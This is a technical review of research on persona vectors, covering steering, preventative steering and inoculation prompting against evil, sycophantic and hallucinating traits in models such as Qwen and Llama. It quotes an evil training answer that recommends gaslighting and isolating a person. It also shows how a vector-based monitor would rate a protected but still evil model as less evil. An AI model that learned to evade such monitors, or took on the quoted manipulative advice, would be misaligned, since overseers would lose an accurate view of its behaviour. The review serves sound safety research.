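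In a test of the extraversion direction, the model was given ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five typical of introverts, and had to choose the five that fitted it best. With the most reliable vector, the number of extraverted choices rose in steps as the coefficient went from −0.4 to 0.4. Outside that range the model wrote gibberish.

The test's format guarantees part of this result, because a model that has to choose five statements can drop an extraverted one only by choosing an introverted one. If subtraction had made the model indifferent, it would have chosen a mixture, so choosing only introverted ones indicates a preference. But the test can't show how strong that preference is, or whether the model would behave like an introvert outside the test.

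Frising and Balcells saw little effect of steering on open-ended answers. They inspected the answers without scoring them, and note that a reply to an unhappy customer may show little personality. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect even on the choice of statements.

The method used to build the vectors may also have contributed. *The Steerable Self* steers small Llama models towards high and low levels of the same five dimensions. Vectors computed as a difference of means had the most consistent effect in both directions, and at the best layer they raised the judge's average scores by about 25%. Steering with directions taken from probes did not work reliably, and neither did removing a direction. Persona vectors are also differences of means, so this is the most encouraging result for the idea that subtracting a vector can produce a meaningful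 trait of its own. However, psychologists had already described the low ends of these five dimensions, and there is no such description for sycophancy.

### Defaults that barely move

The audit of 53 traits by Zeng and colleagues covers many more behaviours. Under the thresholds given earlier, the traits divide as follows:

| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
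| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 5 |

The row for gpt-oss-20b omits evil because the model refused to write the examples. Zeng and colleagues found an evil direction in the same model with another method, so a failed extraction does not prove that a model lacks the direction.

All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. At the highest coefficient, their scores rose by only 3.8 points on average in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. Exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole and excessive validation, gained the most. Of 17 therapist traits, both models showed the same six by default, and a psychologist who had not seen the results judged all six desirable.

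The study does not include systematic sweeps of negative coefficients, so it does not establish what subtracting a default trait does. Default traits would be the best ones to test because their scores have plenty of room to fall, unlike an ordinary model's evil score. A judge could easily tell if subtracting empathy led to cold or cruel answers instead of neutral ones.

The researchers also added two vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, and in 67 only one did. In the remaining 40, both fell by more than 20 points from the levels they reached alone. All 40 consisted of two steerable traits, with no natural trait in any of them.

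Zeng and colleagues describe the natural traits as anchors, but simple cancellation could produce the same pattern. If two vectors point in opposite directions, adding both would leave the model roughly where it started. Two steerable traits would then return to their low starting scores, and the pair would count as a mutual loss. If one trait was natural, it would return to its high starting score and appear to have won. Two unrelated vectors could also cause a mutual loss by pushing the model too far, so the 40 mutual-loss pairs are not a count of opposites. Comparing the cosines of those pairs with those of the other pairs would help to distinguish the two causes.

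### Why steering has the reverse effect on some prompts

Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) added steering vectors to Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about its behaviour and personality. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

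A steering vector is an average over many questions, so subtracting it can strengthen the trait on some of them. Suppose that, for each of three questions, we take the activation for an answer that shows the trait and subtract the activation for an answer that doesn't, and that this gives the invented values (4, 1), (4, −1) and (−2, 3). The steering vector is their average, (2, 1), and its dot products with the three differences are 9, 7 and −1. Adding the vector therefore moves the model towards the trait on the first two questions and slightly away from it on the third. Subtracting the vector does the reverse, so it strengthens the trait on the third question. This happens because the average direction is wrong for that question, not because the model's character has been inverted.

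This predicts that steering should be more reliable when the individual differences point the same way, and Braun and colleagues found that it was. Steering also worked better when the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters along the steering vector, with a large gap between the clusters relative to the spread within them. Bas and Novak found no link between the raw size of the gap and how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.045 across their 50 behaviours), perhaps because a wide gap doesn't help much if the answers on each side are widely scattered.

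*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same experiments, concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to represent many behaviours. The experiments also undermine the idea that each trait has one axis. Vectors built from the same questions with different prompt formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they steered about equally well. If several nearly unrelated directions all add a trait, their negatives are also nearly unrelated and may not lead to the same opposite.

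Comparing equal steps in both directions helps to separate a real signed effect from disturbance. If f(α) is the change in a score at coefficient α, then

part that depends on the sign = (f(α) − f(−α)) / 2

part that does not = (f(α) + f(−α)) / 2

A vector that carries a trait should have mainly the first kind of effect, and a push that merely disturbs the model should have mainly the second. The published figures of Perin and colleagues for Llama and of Kelkar and colleagues for Qwen give:

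| Measurement | Change at +α | Change at −α | Depends on sign | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories, evil edit | −4.4 | +5.4 | −4.9 | +0.5 |
| Agreement on philosophy, sycophancy edit | +3.2 | −2.9 | +3.1 | +0.2 |
| Agreement on politics, sycophancy edit | −0.8 | −8.2 | +3.7 | −4.5 |
| Sycophancy logit, random vectors | −0.76 | −1.10 | +0.17 | −0.93 |

The evil edit and the sycophancy edit on philosophy behave almost like signed axes over this range. On politics, more than half of the drop in agreement after subtracting the sycophancy edit would also have occurred if the researchers had added it. Researchers who only subtracted the edit would have attributed the whole drop to removing sycophancy.

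### Scoring the opposite trait

None of these experiments subtracts the original persona vectors from an ordinary model and rates the answers for the opposite trait on a scale of its own. For that, each trait needs two kinds of question, one where the trait would be a mistake and one where its opposite would be:

| Trait | The trait would be a mistake | The opposite would be a mistake |
|---|---|---|
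| Evil | A user asks how to treat a defeated rival | A user asks whether to keep money they have earned |
| Sycophancy | A user states something false | A user states something true |
| Hallucination | A user asks about a book that doesn't exist | A user asks for the capital of France |

If subtraction only removes a trait, mistakes of the first kind should become rarer and mistakes of the second kind should stay as rare as before. If the vector is a signed axis, mistakes of the second kind should become more common as the coefficient grows, while the answers remain fluent. If subtraction is just damaging the model, answers to both kinds of question should become less coherent, and random vectors of the same size should have a similar effect.

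The advice study's split between warranted and unwarranted pushback fits this pattern, as do Qwen's responses to 16 factual claims, but a convincing test would need many more questions. If a model wrongly contradicted none of 300 true claims, researchers could be 95% confident that its real rate of wrongful contradiction was below about 1%. The answers would need to be open-ended, since a forced choice prevents the model from evading the question or responding with nonsense. The judges would also need to be unaware of which vector produced each answer. Repeating the questions after a hostile or flattering prompt would also test for the Waluigi effect.

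## How preventative steering works

In preventative steering, developers add the unwanted trait's vector to a model's activations only during fine-tuning, so the finished model runs without steering. Subtracting the vector at inference, by contrast, changes the activations every time someone uses the model.

### The procedure

In one of the training examples that Grant and colleagues print, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives. The answer recommends gaslighting the person and cutting them off from anyone who might disagree. Fine-tuning on answers of this kind raised the evil score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0 to 91.7. Preventative steering uses the same data and changes one thing about the training:

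1. The researchers extract the evil vector v from the original model and freeze it, so that training cannot alter it.
2. Whenever the model processes a training example, they add the vector at layer 20, at every token, usually with a steering coefficient α of 2.
3. They compute the ordinary loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the training text, and adjust the weights to reduce it. The loss contains no term for evil or any other trait.
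4. After three passes through the data they remove the vector.

The resulting model scored 33.3 for evil. A model trained on a milder data set scored 34.3 without preventative steering and 1.3 with it.

### Supplying the trait from outside

According to Anthropic, preventative steering reduces the pressure on a model's weights to change during training. An ordinary model gives malicious answers a low probability, so training on them has to change something to raise it. One way is to change the weights so that they always write more of the evil direction into the residual stream, and that change persists whatever a user later asks. If developers add the vector to the residual stream during training, there is less need for the weights to produce it. Removing the vector afterward also removes the evil behavior it caused.

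Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the original work, compares preventative steering to "giving a model a fish instead of teaching it to fish" (quoted in Movieguide's *Why Scientists Are Programming Bad Traits into AI Models*). Anthropic compares it to a vaccine, since a dose of evil makes the model more resilient to evil training data. The analogy is loose, as Anthropic says, because a vaccine protects against later infections by causing a lasting change in the body, whereas preventative steering has to be present during training and, according to Anthropic, works by preventing a lasting change. That explanation gives no reason to expect protection if someone later fine-tuned the model on evil data without the vector.

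Changlin Li, co-founder of the AI Safety Awareness Project, raises a different concern in the same article. Many people in AI safety want to keep the tools that monitor a model out of its training, in case the model learns to evade them. Grant and colleagues' measurements show how a monitor could fail. They had each trained model read evil answers and compared its projections onto the evil vector with the original model's. The average projection was 5.7 higher for the unprotected model and 7.0 lower for the model trained with preventative steering. A monitor that relied on this vector would therefore rate the protected model as less evil than the original, although the protected model scores 33.3 for evil and the original scores 0.

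### Teaching a model new facts

Developers need to know what else preventative steering blocks, because a method that stopped all learning would also stop a model from learning evil. The persona-vector researchers tested this with new facts. A model trained to state facts it did not know before might learn those facts, or it might develop a general tendency to state unfamiliar things confidently, whether or not they are true, because it has little to distinguish a new fact from an invented one.

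The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mostly could not know, and rephrase each one as 20 short conversations. They fine-tuned the model on these conversations and tested it with new phrasings of the questions. Plain fine-tuning taught the facts but also made the model hallucinate more. They then looked for the coefficient at which each kind of steering brought the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20:

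| Model | Coefficient | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | 6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | none | 93% |
| Plain fine-tuning, then subtraction at inference | 2.0 | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |

Preventative steering preserved 84% of the model's gains from plain fine-tuning and left its MMLU score intact. Subtraction preserved 36% of the gains and lowered the MMLU score. If recalling a new fact and making one up both depend on a tendency to state unfamiliar things, subtracting the vector at every token will suppress both.

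This result is the best evidence that preventative steering can separate a trait from the content that would otherwise introduce it. It comes from one model and one set of facts, and the 14-point loss in accuracy would matter to a company fine-tuning a model to teach it facts.

### Which way training pushes

Anthropic's explanation makes a claim about what training does to the weights, which Grant and colleagues set out to measure. They start from the loss, which for each token of a training answer is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 2.5% has a loss of about 3.7. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

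For any activation h, calculus gives the direction in which a small change to h would reduce the loss L fastest. This direction is −∂L/∂h, the negative of the gradient. Grant and colleagues compare it with the persona vector:

C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

They average this gradient cosine over the tokens of the training answers to get C. If C is positive, moving the activations further along the evil vector would make the training text more probable, so training amplifies evil. If C is negative, moving them in the opposite direction would do this, so training pushes against evil.

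Before any fine-tuning, C on 200 evil answers was 0.0122 without the evil vector and −0.0214 with it. Adding the vector therefore makes evil data push the model away from evil, at least along this one direction.

These cosines are tiny. Two random directions often have a cosine this large, so a value of 0.0122 at a single token would mean nothing. Chance values should nearly cancel out when averaged over all the tokens of 200 answers, and along a random direction they did. But because the cosines are so small, most of the training signal has nothing to do with the evil vector.

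Training also counteracts added vectors unrelated to evil. When Grant and colleagues added a random vector of the same length, training counteracted it even more strongly than it had the evil vector. But training still pushed the model towards evil, and the model acquired 98% as much evil as an unprotected model. Training seems to correct any large addition that is not needed to fit the data, and this protects the model only if the addition points along the trait.

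Training changes weights, not activations, so the effect of steering the activations might not carry over to what the model learns. To check, the researchers took one training step with the vector and another without it, then measured how each step had changed the activations with the vector removed. At layers 20 and 24, the step with the vector moved the activations less towards evil, or further away from it, than the step without it for all 100 training answers tested. At layer 16, this was true for 88 of them.

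The push against evil fades as training goes on. With the vector present, C went from about −0.023 at the start to −0.004 at the end, because the weights had adapted to the vector, which left less to correct. Measured without the vector, C rose from 0.0122 to 0.0308 over the same training. So if someone removed the vector and kept fine-tuning on the evil data, the training signal would point more directly towards evil than it did for the original model. This is the opposite of vaccination, which protects a person against later exposure. But C is a cosine, so it measures only the direction of the push, not how quickly such a model would turn evil.

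### Forcing the direction of the push

A reversed gradient might accompany the protection without causing it. Grant and colleagues tested this by leaving the vector out and editing the training signal directly. At every layer and every token, they split the direction −∂L/∂h into a part along the evil vector and everything else. Then they did one of three things to the part along the vector: they made it always point away from evil, made it always point towards evil, or deleted it. They trained each model for one pass through the evil data:

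| Training | Signal unedited | Forced away from evil | Forced towards evil | Evil part deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Preventative steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| No protection, editing a random direction | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |

Forcing the signal away from evil almost eliminated the trait, while the same edit along a random direction did nothing. The model's coherence was still 81.8 out of 100, so the low evil score was not just a result of damage to the model. The high evil scores are less reliable. Forcing the signal towards evil left an unprotected model with a coherence of 31.0, and the same edit on harmless data produced an evil score of 97.7, again with a large loss of coherence. So the direction of the edit affects whether the model becomes evil, but the extreme scores come partly from damaged models.

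The results in the last column are harder to explain. Deleting the evil part of the training signal hardly protected an otherwise unprotected model (89.6), so a model can learn evil from the rest of the signal. CAFT also removes the training signal along a direction, so any protection it gives must depend on something more, such as its change to the activations. Preventative steering had lowered the evil score by 66 points in this experiment, and about 46 points of that reduction remained after the deletion.

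Much of the protection must therefore come from other changes to the training signal. Grant and colleagues compared the signal with and without the vector and found that one direction accounts for 65% of the difference (by squared size), but its cosine with the evil vector is only 0.254. From these figures they calculate that less than 8% of the difference lies along the evil vector. They don't identify what the rest does.

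A developer also could not use a forced signal as a defence, because it keeps pushing in the same direction at every step. After three passes through the data, it had moved the average projection onto the evil vector from −22.8 to −859.8, and the model wrote nonsense. Preventative steering with a coefficient of 2 moved the projection from −22.8 to −30.2, where it stayed, because this method pushes only until the weights have adapted to the vector. With a coefficient of 100, the push was too strong for this limit to protect the model, which again wrote nonsense.

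### What the loss adds

Adding the vector with a coefficient of 2 raised the loss on the evil answers from 3.703 to 3.968, meaning the probability of a typical token fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. A random vector of the same length raised the loss by nearly as much. If the vector supplied exactly what the training data require, it should have made the evil answers more probable and lowered the loss.

The loss does fall for smaller coefficients. It was lowest at about 0.75, close to the point where the gradient cosine changes sign, and calculus explains why. Raising the coefficient by a small amount moves the activation at every token by that amount times v. The loss therefore changes by

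dL/dα = −Σ gₜ · v

where gₜ is the direction −∂L/∂h at token t and the sum runs over all the tokens. As long as training pushes towards the vector on balance, adding more of it lowers the loss. Once training pushes against the vector, adding more raises the loss. The minimum lies where one turns into the other.

The earlier invented example, in which a data set would move a model 3 units towards a trait, shows both quantities at once. Suppose the loss is (x − 3)², where x is the number of units the developers add. The push along the vector is then 2(3 − x):

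| Units added | Loss | Push along the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | +6 |
| 2 | 1 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |
| 7 | 16 | −8 |

Training leaves the trait unchanged at 3 units and reduces it at 5. Someone who looked only at the loss might miss this and think that 5 units were worse than 3.

The formula holds exactly for the summed push, so agreement between the two curves is expected. The gradient cosine differs slightly because it counts every token equally, however large its gradient. Grant and colleagues therefore checked it on 44 combinations of vector, data and prompt. It changed sign within 0.41 of the coefficient with the lowest loss, and typically within 0.18. They suggest that loss and gradient both summarize the same errors, with the loss reflecting their size and the gradient their direction.

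Most of the protection comes from coefficients larger than the one that gives the lowest loss. At a coefficient of 1, already a little past that point, the model still reached an evil score of 63.3. The score fell to 33.3 at 2 and to 2.8 at 9, while the loss rose. Anthropic's explanation is that the vector supplies the change so the weights don't have to. This fits coefficients up to about 0.75, but at larger ones the vector supplies more evil than the data require, and training has to counteract the excess. Matching the data may not be enough partly because the lowest loss is an average. Some tokens need far more of the vector than others, so no constant addition can suit them all.

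### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also supply a trait in words, through inoculation prompting. They add a request for the unwanted trait to each training prompt, then leave the request out when people use the model. Grant and colleagues, for example, requested a mindset that "seeks to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans".

The content of the request matters. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested several prompts on models learning to write insecure code. A general request for bad behaviour and a specific one that mentioned insecure code both prevented emergent misalignment, but an irrelevant phrase did not. Grant and colleagues found the same with evil data, where models trained with random facts or neutral instructions in the prompts kept at least 95% of the evil. This counts against the idea that the model just learns to be evil whenever it sees an unusual cue, because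 a random fact would then work as well as a request for cruelty.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes inoculation prompting as "explaining away", and gives a measure of how much a request explains:

A = log P(answer | prompt with the request) − log P(answer | ordinary prompt)

As an invented example, suppose an evil answer has a probability of 20% in the training data. With an ordinary prompt, the model gives it 0.1%, so training has to make it 200 times more probable. With the request in the prompt, the model already gives it 10%, so training only has to change the weights enough to double that. The request accounts for the remaining factor of 100, and A is the logarithm of that factor.

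Grant and colleagues' measurements fit this account better for inoculation prompting than for preventative steering. They chose strengths at which the two methods interfered about equally with learning a harmless habit:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, evil data | No protection | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before training | 3.703 | 3.968 | 3.358 |
| Gradient cosine before training | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
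| Change in projection after training | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |
| Evil score after training | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |

Inoculation prompting and preventative steering end with nearly the same evil score but work differently. The request used in inoculation prompting makes the evil answers less surprising and leaves almost no push along the evil vector in either direction. Its protection doesn't seem to depend on that push, because deleting the evil part of the training signal left the evil score about the same (1.1, compared with 1.2). Preventative steering adds the vector, which makes the answers more surprising and reverses the push. This reversal may be why preventative steering can also reduce a trait that a model already has, which inoculation prompting does only slightly.

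The size of the gradient reversal does not measure how well a defence works. On Llama-3.1-8B, preventative steering shifted the gradient about seven times as far as inoculation prompting did, but it left an evil score of 55.8, compared with 0.9 for inoculation prompting.

The number of different requests the developers use also makes a large difference. Qwen's evil score after training was 1.7 with one fixed request, 31.6 when the researchers chose at random from three requests for each example, and 75.7 when they chose from ten. The gradient at a single step looks much the same with one request or several, so they suspect that the difference comes from consistency from step to step.

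Neither method removes all knowledge of the trait. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) looked for prompts that bring back a behaviour after inoculation. The most effective prompts put the model into an internal state close to its state during training, and this similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording did. The result is a correlation for two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. It suggests that an inoculated model has learned the behaviour to some extent but shows it less by default.

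The effect of preventative steering also seems to depend on context. Grant and colleagues normally tested their models with the system prompt they had used in training. When they switched to Qwen's standard system prompt, the evil score of the model trained with preventative steering fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the score of the model trained without it fell by only 6.7 points. So most of the evil that remained after preventative steering depended on the training prompt. A developer who tested the model only with the standard prompt would have thought that preventative steering had prevented almost all of it.

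### What a strong dose blocks

Grant and colleagues rewrote all the evil answers in capital letters to test whether the methods block only evil. A perfectly selective defence would let the model learn to write in capitals but not to be evil.

| Protection | Evil score | Share of letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
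| Preventative steering, coefficient 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Inoculation prompting, three requests | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Inoculation prompting, one request | 1.8 | 2.4% |

With both methods, settings that nearly eliminated evil also kept the model from learning to answer in capitals, a habit that has nothing to do with evil. This side effect is much worse than in the new-facts experiment, where the model lost 14 points of accuracy. The test is also harder, because the data contained no examples of evil without capitals or capitals without evil.

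A standard benchmark such as MMLU would not reveal this drawback, because it tests what the model knew before fine-tuning, while preventative steering interferes with what the model learns during fine-tuning. Anthropic reports little or no loss on MMLU, and in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* the MMLU score varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering coefficient went from 0 to 3.

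### The weak defence against hallucination

Preventative steering works much less well for hallucination than for evil. In Grant and colleagues' tests, an unprotected Qwen2.5-7B reached a hallucination score of 99.3, and one trained with a steering coefficient of 9 still reached 86.0. Inoculation prompting brought the score down to 60.7. Coefficients of about 1.1 or higher did reverse the push along the vector's direction, so reversing the push does not guarantee protection.

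Preventative steering can work without reversing a gradient's push towards the trait. On sycophantic data, the gradient cosine was already slightly negative without any vector (−0.0013), so there was no push towards sycophancy to reverse. Steering still lowered the sycophancy score from 94.2 to 37.1.

The gradient cosine has still predicted the effect of preventative steering reasonably well. In Qwen3-4B, which was not used to develop the method, the push towards talking like a pirate was positive and the vector reversed it. Preventative steering then cut the pirate score from 95.2 to 2.5. For hallucination, the push was negative from the start, and preventative steering barely lowered the score (99.2 to 98.5). The researchers could have predicted both outcomes from a few hundred examples before any fine-tuning.

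*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* found the same weakness in three models. With a coefficient of 3, hallucination remained at 77% in Qwen2.5-7B, 95% in Llama-3.1-8B and 70% in Qwen2.5-14B. The vector had a far larger effect on compliance with harmful requests, which it was not meant to change. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had made the models comply with many such requests, and preventative steering reversed much of that. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61% to 22% in Llama. Most of the change came at coefficients of 1.25 or less, where the models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the drop in harmful compliance is large and appears in all three models.

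These failures seem to contradict the new-facts experiment, where a coefficient of 1.25 was enough to return hallucination to its original level. However, the new-facts conversations stated things as facts and encouraged hallucination only as a side effect, while the later studies trained on openly fabricated answers. The new-facts experiment also steered every layer, while the later studies steered one. Steering every layer while training on the openly fabricated answers would show which difference is responsible.

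## Whether preventative steering turns a trait into its opposite

A model trained with preventative steering may fail to learn the trait, ending up with about as much of it as it had before training. It may also end up with less of the trait than it started with. Or it may develop the opposite trait. For example, a model trained with the sycophancy vector might start to contradict its users needlessly. Only this last outcome would show that the trait has a second end.

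An ordinary trait score stops at 0, so it can't register inversion, and it registers overshoot only if the model started well above 0. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to show each of seven traits, with and without the trait's own vector at layer 20:

| Trait | Coefficient | Before training | Trained without the vector | Trained with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 2 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 32.8 |
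| Sycophancy | 2 | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 |
| Hallucination | 9 | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Talking like a pirate | 2 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Answering in Spanish | 2 | 1.2 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| Writing in capitals | 2 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Optimism | 2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 67.5 |

Five of the traits started within two points of 0, where overshooting and only preventing an increase give almost the same score. Of the two traits that started high enough to fall noticeably, optimism ended 10 points below its starting score and hallucination ended 66 points above.

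### Why ordinary data should produce overshoot

The earlier invented example, with a push of 3 units from the data and a dose of 5, follows a simple rule. If the data would move the model D units and the developers add a units, the model ends at

final position = D − a

Ordinary data teach none of the trait, so D is 0 and any positive dose should overshoot.

The simplest case is a model trained on answers it wrote itself. Without steering, such data have nothing to teach it. With αv added to its activations, the model gives its own answers a lower probability than before, and training has to restore them. If the weights do this by writing −αv into the residual stream, then

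during training: h − αv + αv = h

after the vector is removed: h − αv

Subtraction at inference also produces the second line. So if the weights compensate fully, preventative steering on ordinary data is permanent subtraction and should produce whatever lies at the other end of the vector.

*Persona Vectors* reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on medical questions, once with correct answers and once with the model's own, while a persona vector was added at every layer. Without the vectors, neither data set made the model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. With them, the evil score stayed at 0, and the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from above 0 to about 0. This fall is the clearest evidence of overshoot, because the model's own answers don't teach it to flatter less, so the vector must have caused the change.

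Subtraction at inference has a similar effect on trait scores. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* reports that three unmodified models scored between 4% and 34% on sycophancy and hallucination, and that subtracting the vector brought every score below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% except for hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, where it dropped to 40%.

Preventative steering is not fully equivalent to subtracting the vector at inference, however. In the new-facts experiment, subtraction at inference lowered the MMLU score and preventative steering did not. If training had put a constant −αv into the weights, it should have lowered the score just as much. Training may instead have compensated for the vector mainly where it affected the training answers, leaving the model's other knowledge unchanged.

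A model could also score 0 on hallucination while claiming not to know things it does know, and MMLU would not reveal this because it is a multiple-choice exam. A preliminary run with the evil vector, at a coefficient of 3, is somewhat reassuring about learning in general. The model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 72.4 before fine-tuning and 68.8 after fine-tuning without the vector. Its rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4%, as it did without the vector. The hallucination vector is more likely than the evil vector to make a model refuse questions it can answer, so it would need a similar check with open-ended questions.

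### Less evil on the vector, more evil in the answers

On evil data, the rule D − a predicts the projection but not the behaviour. A coefficient of 2 supplies more of the vector than those data require, so the trained model's projection should end below the original model's. It did, but the trained model was more evil than the original.

The two measures can diverge because preventative steering pushes the model past its starting point along only one direction. The model can still learn to be evil along other directions from the rest of the training signal.

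Grant and colleagues point out that only the differences between models are meaningful here, so the lower projection does not mean a negative amount of evil either.

The gap between vector and behaviour is widest for hallucination, where reversing the direction of steering along the vector gave little protection. A poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain this. Grant and colleagues steered layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. The tests in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* used layer 16, as the original researchers had for hallucination, and the results were only slightly better.

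These experiments differ in both the data and the number of layers steered:

| Training data | Layers steered | Trait | Result of preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or self-written medical answers | All | Sycophancy, hallucination | Fell below the starting score, to about 0 |
| New facts | All | Hallucination | Returned to the starting score of about 20 |
| Wrong medical answers | All | Evil | Eliminated at a coefficient of 3 |
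| Optimistic answers | One | Optimism | Fell 10 points below the starting score |
| Openly evil answers | One | Evil | Stayed 33 points above the starting score |
| Openly fabricated answers | One | Hallucination | Stayed at 70–95% |

The optimism run shows that steering a single layer can cause overshoot. Without the vector, optimistic data raised the optimism score by only 11 points, while evil data raised the evil score by more than 90. This suggests that overshoot depends largely on how much of the trait the data teach. The number of layers probably matters too, because adding a vector at all 28 layers changes the activations more than adding it at one. It would be useful to add a run that steers one layer during training on ordinary data, for a trait such as hallucination whose score has room to fall.

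### Removing a trait the model already has

Preventative steering can also reduce a trait that earlier training has put into a model. Grant and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil answers until it scored 91.7 for evil. They then trained it further on the same answers with the evil vector added. Compared with further training without the vector, the final score was 8.9 points lower with a coefficient of 0.5, 61.0 points lower with a coefficient of 2 and 88.4 points lower with a coefficient of 9.

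At each of these strengths, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the protection that the same strength gave a model that had never been evil. So the model ends up at about the same score whether it starts at 0 or at 91.7. The rule D − a implies this, since it doesn't include the starting score. It also implies that if the procedure were repeated on the same data, the model would settle at one level rather than move further towards an opposite each time.

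Further training with the vector at a coefficient of 2 lowered a milder case of evil from 34.3 to 2.1. Further training without the vector left the score at 30.3, and a single fixed inoculation prompt left it at 25.5 on average. In other runs, the vector lowered pirate speech from 87.9 to 12.9 and writing in capitals from 97.8 to 25.1, but it failed again for hallucination.

All these models ended with less of the trait than they had before the second round of training, which is literally an overshoot. But the original Qwen scored 0 for evil, pirate speech and capitals, so the vector had only brought the models back towards their original behaviour. Optimism was again the exception, falling from 88.7 to 72.1, below the original model's 77.7.

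### Supplying a trait that developers want

The method does not depend on whether the trait is bad. If a developer adds a kindness vector while training a model on kind answers, hoping to make it kinder, the model should learn less kindness than it would have without the vector, or even become less kind than it was before training.

The closest test of this used optimism. The training data were 1,000 answers that Qwen itself wrote to harmless questions under an instruction to be optimistic. Fine-tuning on them without that instruction raised the model's optimism score from 77.7 to 88.7. Requesting optimism in the training prompts, as in inoculation prompting, left the score almost unchanged at 78.5. Adding the optimism vector during fine-tuning lowered it to 67.5, about 10 points below where it started. That drop is several times the sampling error, and the model's answers remained coherent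 (98.3 out of 100). However, the result comes from a single training run, and a run with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the drop is specific to optimism.

An average score of 67.5 still indicates a fairly optimistic model, but a minority of its answers could be very different. For example, the average would be about 67.5 if 87% of the answers still averaged the original 77.7 and the other 13% scored 0. Those answers could be neutral or gloomy, and distinguishing the two would require a separate rating for pessimism.

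*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that seem to contradict the idea that a model won't learn what a vector already supplies during training. The researchers built a vector that runs from a model's own answers to the reference answers in a training set, added it during fine-tuning, and removed it for testing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then scored 80.1% on GSM8K, compared with 76.9% after plain fine-tuning. At least one of the method's two versions beat plain fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 combinations of three Qwen models and four data sets.

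If the vector had supplied mathematical skill, the rule D − a would predict a lower score once the vector was removed. But a vector from one set of answers to another also includes differences in style, such as how much working they show. Adding the vector during training may have reduced how much the weights had to change to produce that style, so that the model kept more of its own way of solving problems. Adding the vector again during the test removed the gain, which fits this explanation. The experiment measured accuracy rather than character, and it shows that the effect of adding a "good" vector depends on what the vector contains.

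### Steering away from a trait during training

By the same arithmetic, subtracting the evil vector during training to keep the model good should backfire. If the model were trained on its own answers, its weights would learn to add αv to cancel the subtraction. Once the developers stopped subtracting, the activation would be h + αv, and the model would behave as if it were being steered towards evil.

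Grant and colleagues used negative coefficients, down to −6, only to measure the loss and the gradient before training. They did not train a model with the vector subtracted. Their closest experiment forced the training signal towards evil on harmless answers, which made the model evil but much less coherent. When they added the evil vector to the activations in the same kind of run, the evil score never exceeded 1.0 at any checkpoint with a coherence of at least 20. When they used inoculation prompts instead, the score reached 73.6.

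A steady push along the vector can make a model evil without any evil examples. The comparison with subtraction is imperfect because a forced signal keeps pushing at every step, while the push from subtraction should fade as the weights adapt.

Developers could make the same mistake in words, by forbidding a behaviour in the training prompts while the training answers display it. Inoculation prompting makes such answers less surprising to the model, and a prohibition should make them more surprising. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 20% of the training answers are evil and that the model gives evil answers 0.1% of the time under an ordinary prompt. Suppose also that whatever multiplies the odds of an evil answer in training multiplies them equally once the extra instruction is gone:

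| Instruction in training | Evil answers before training, with the instruction | Increase in the odds | Evil answers after training, without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil requested | 10% | 2.25 times | 0.2% |
| None | 0.1% | 250 times | 20% |
| Evil forbidden | 0.01% | 2,500 times | 71% |

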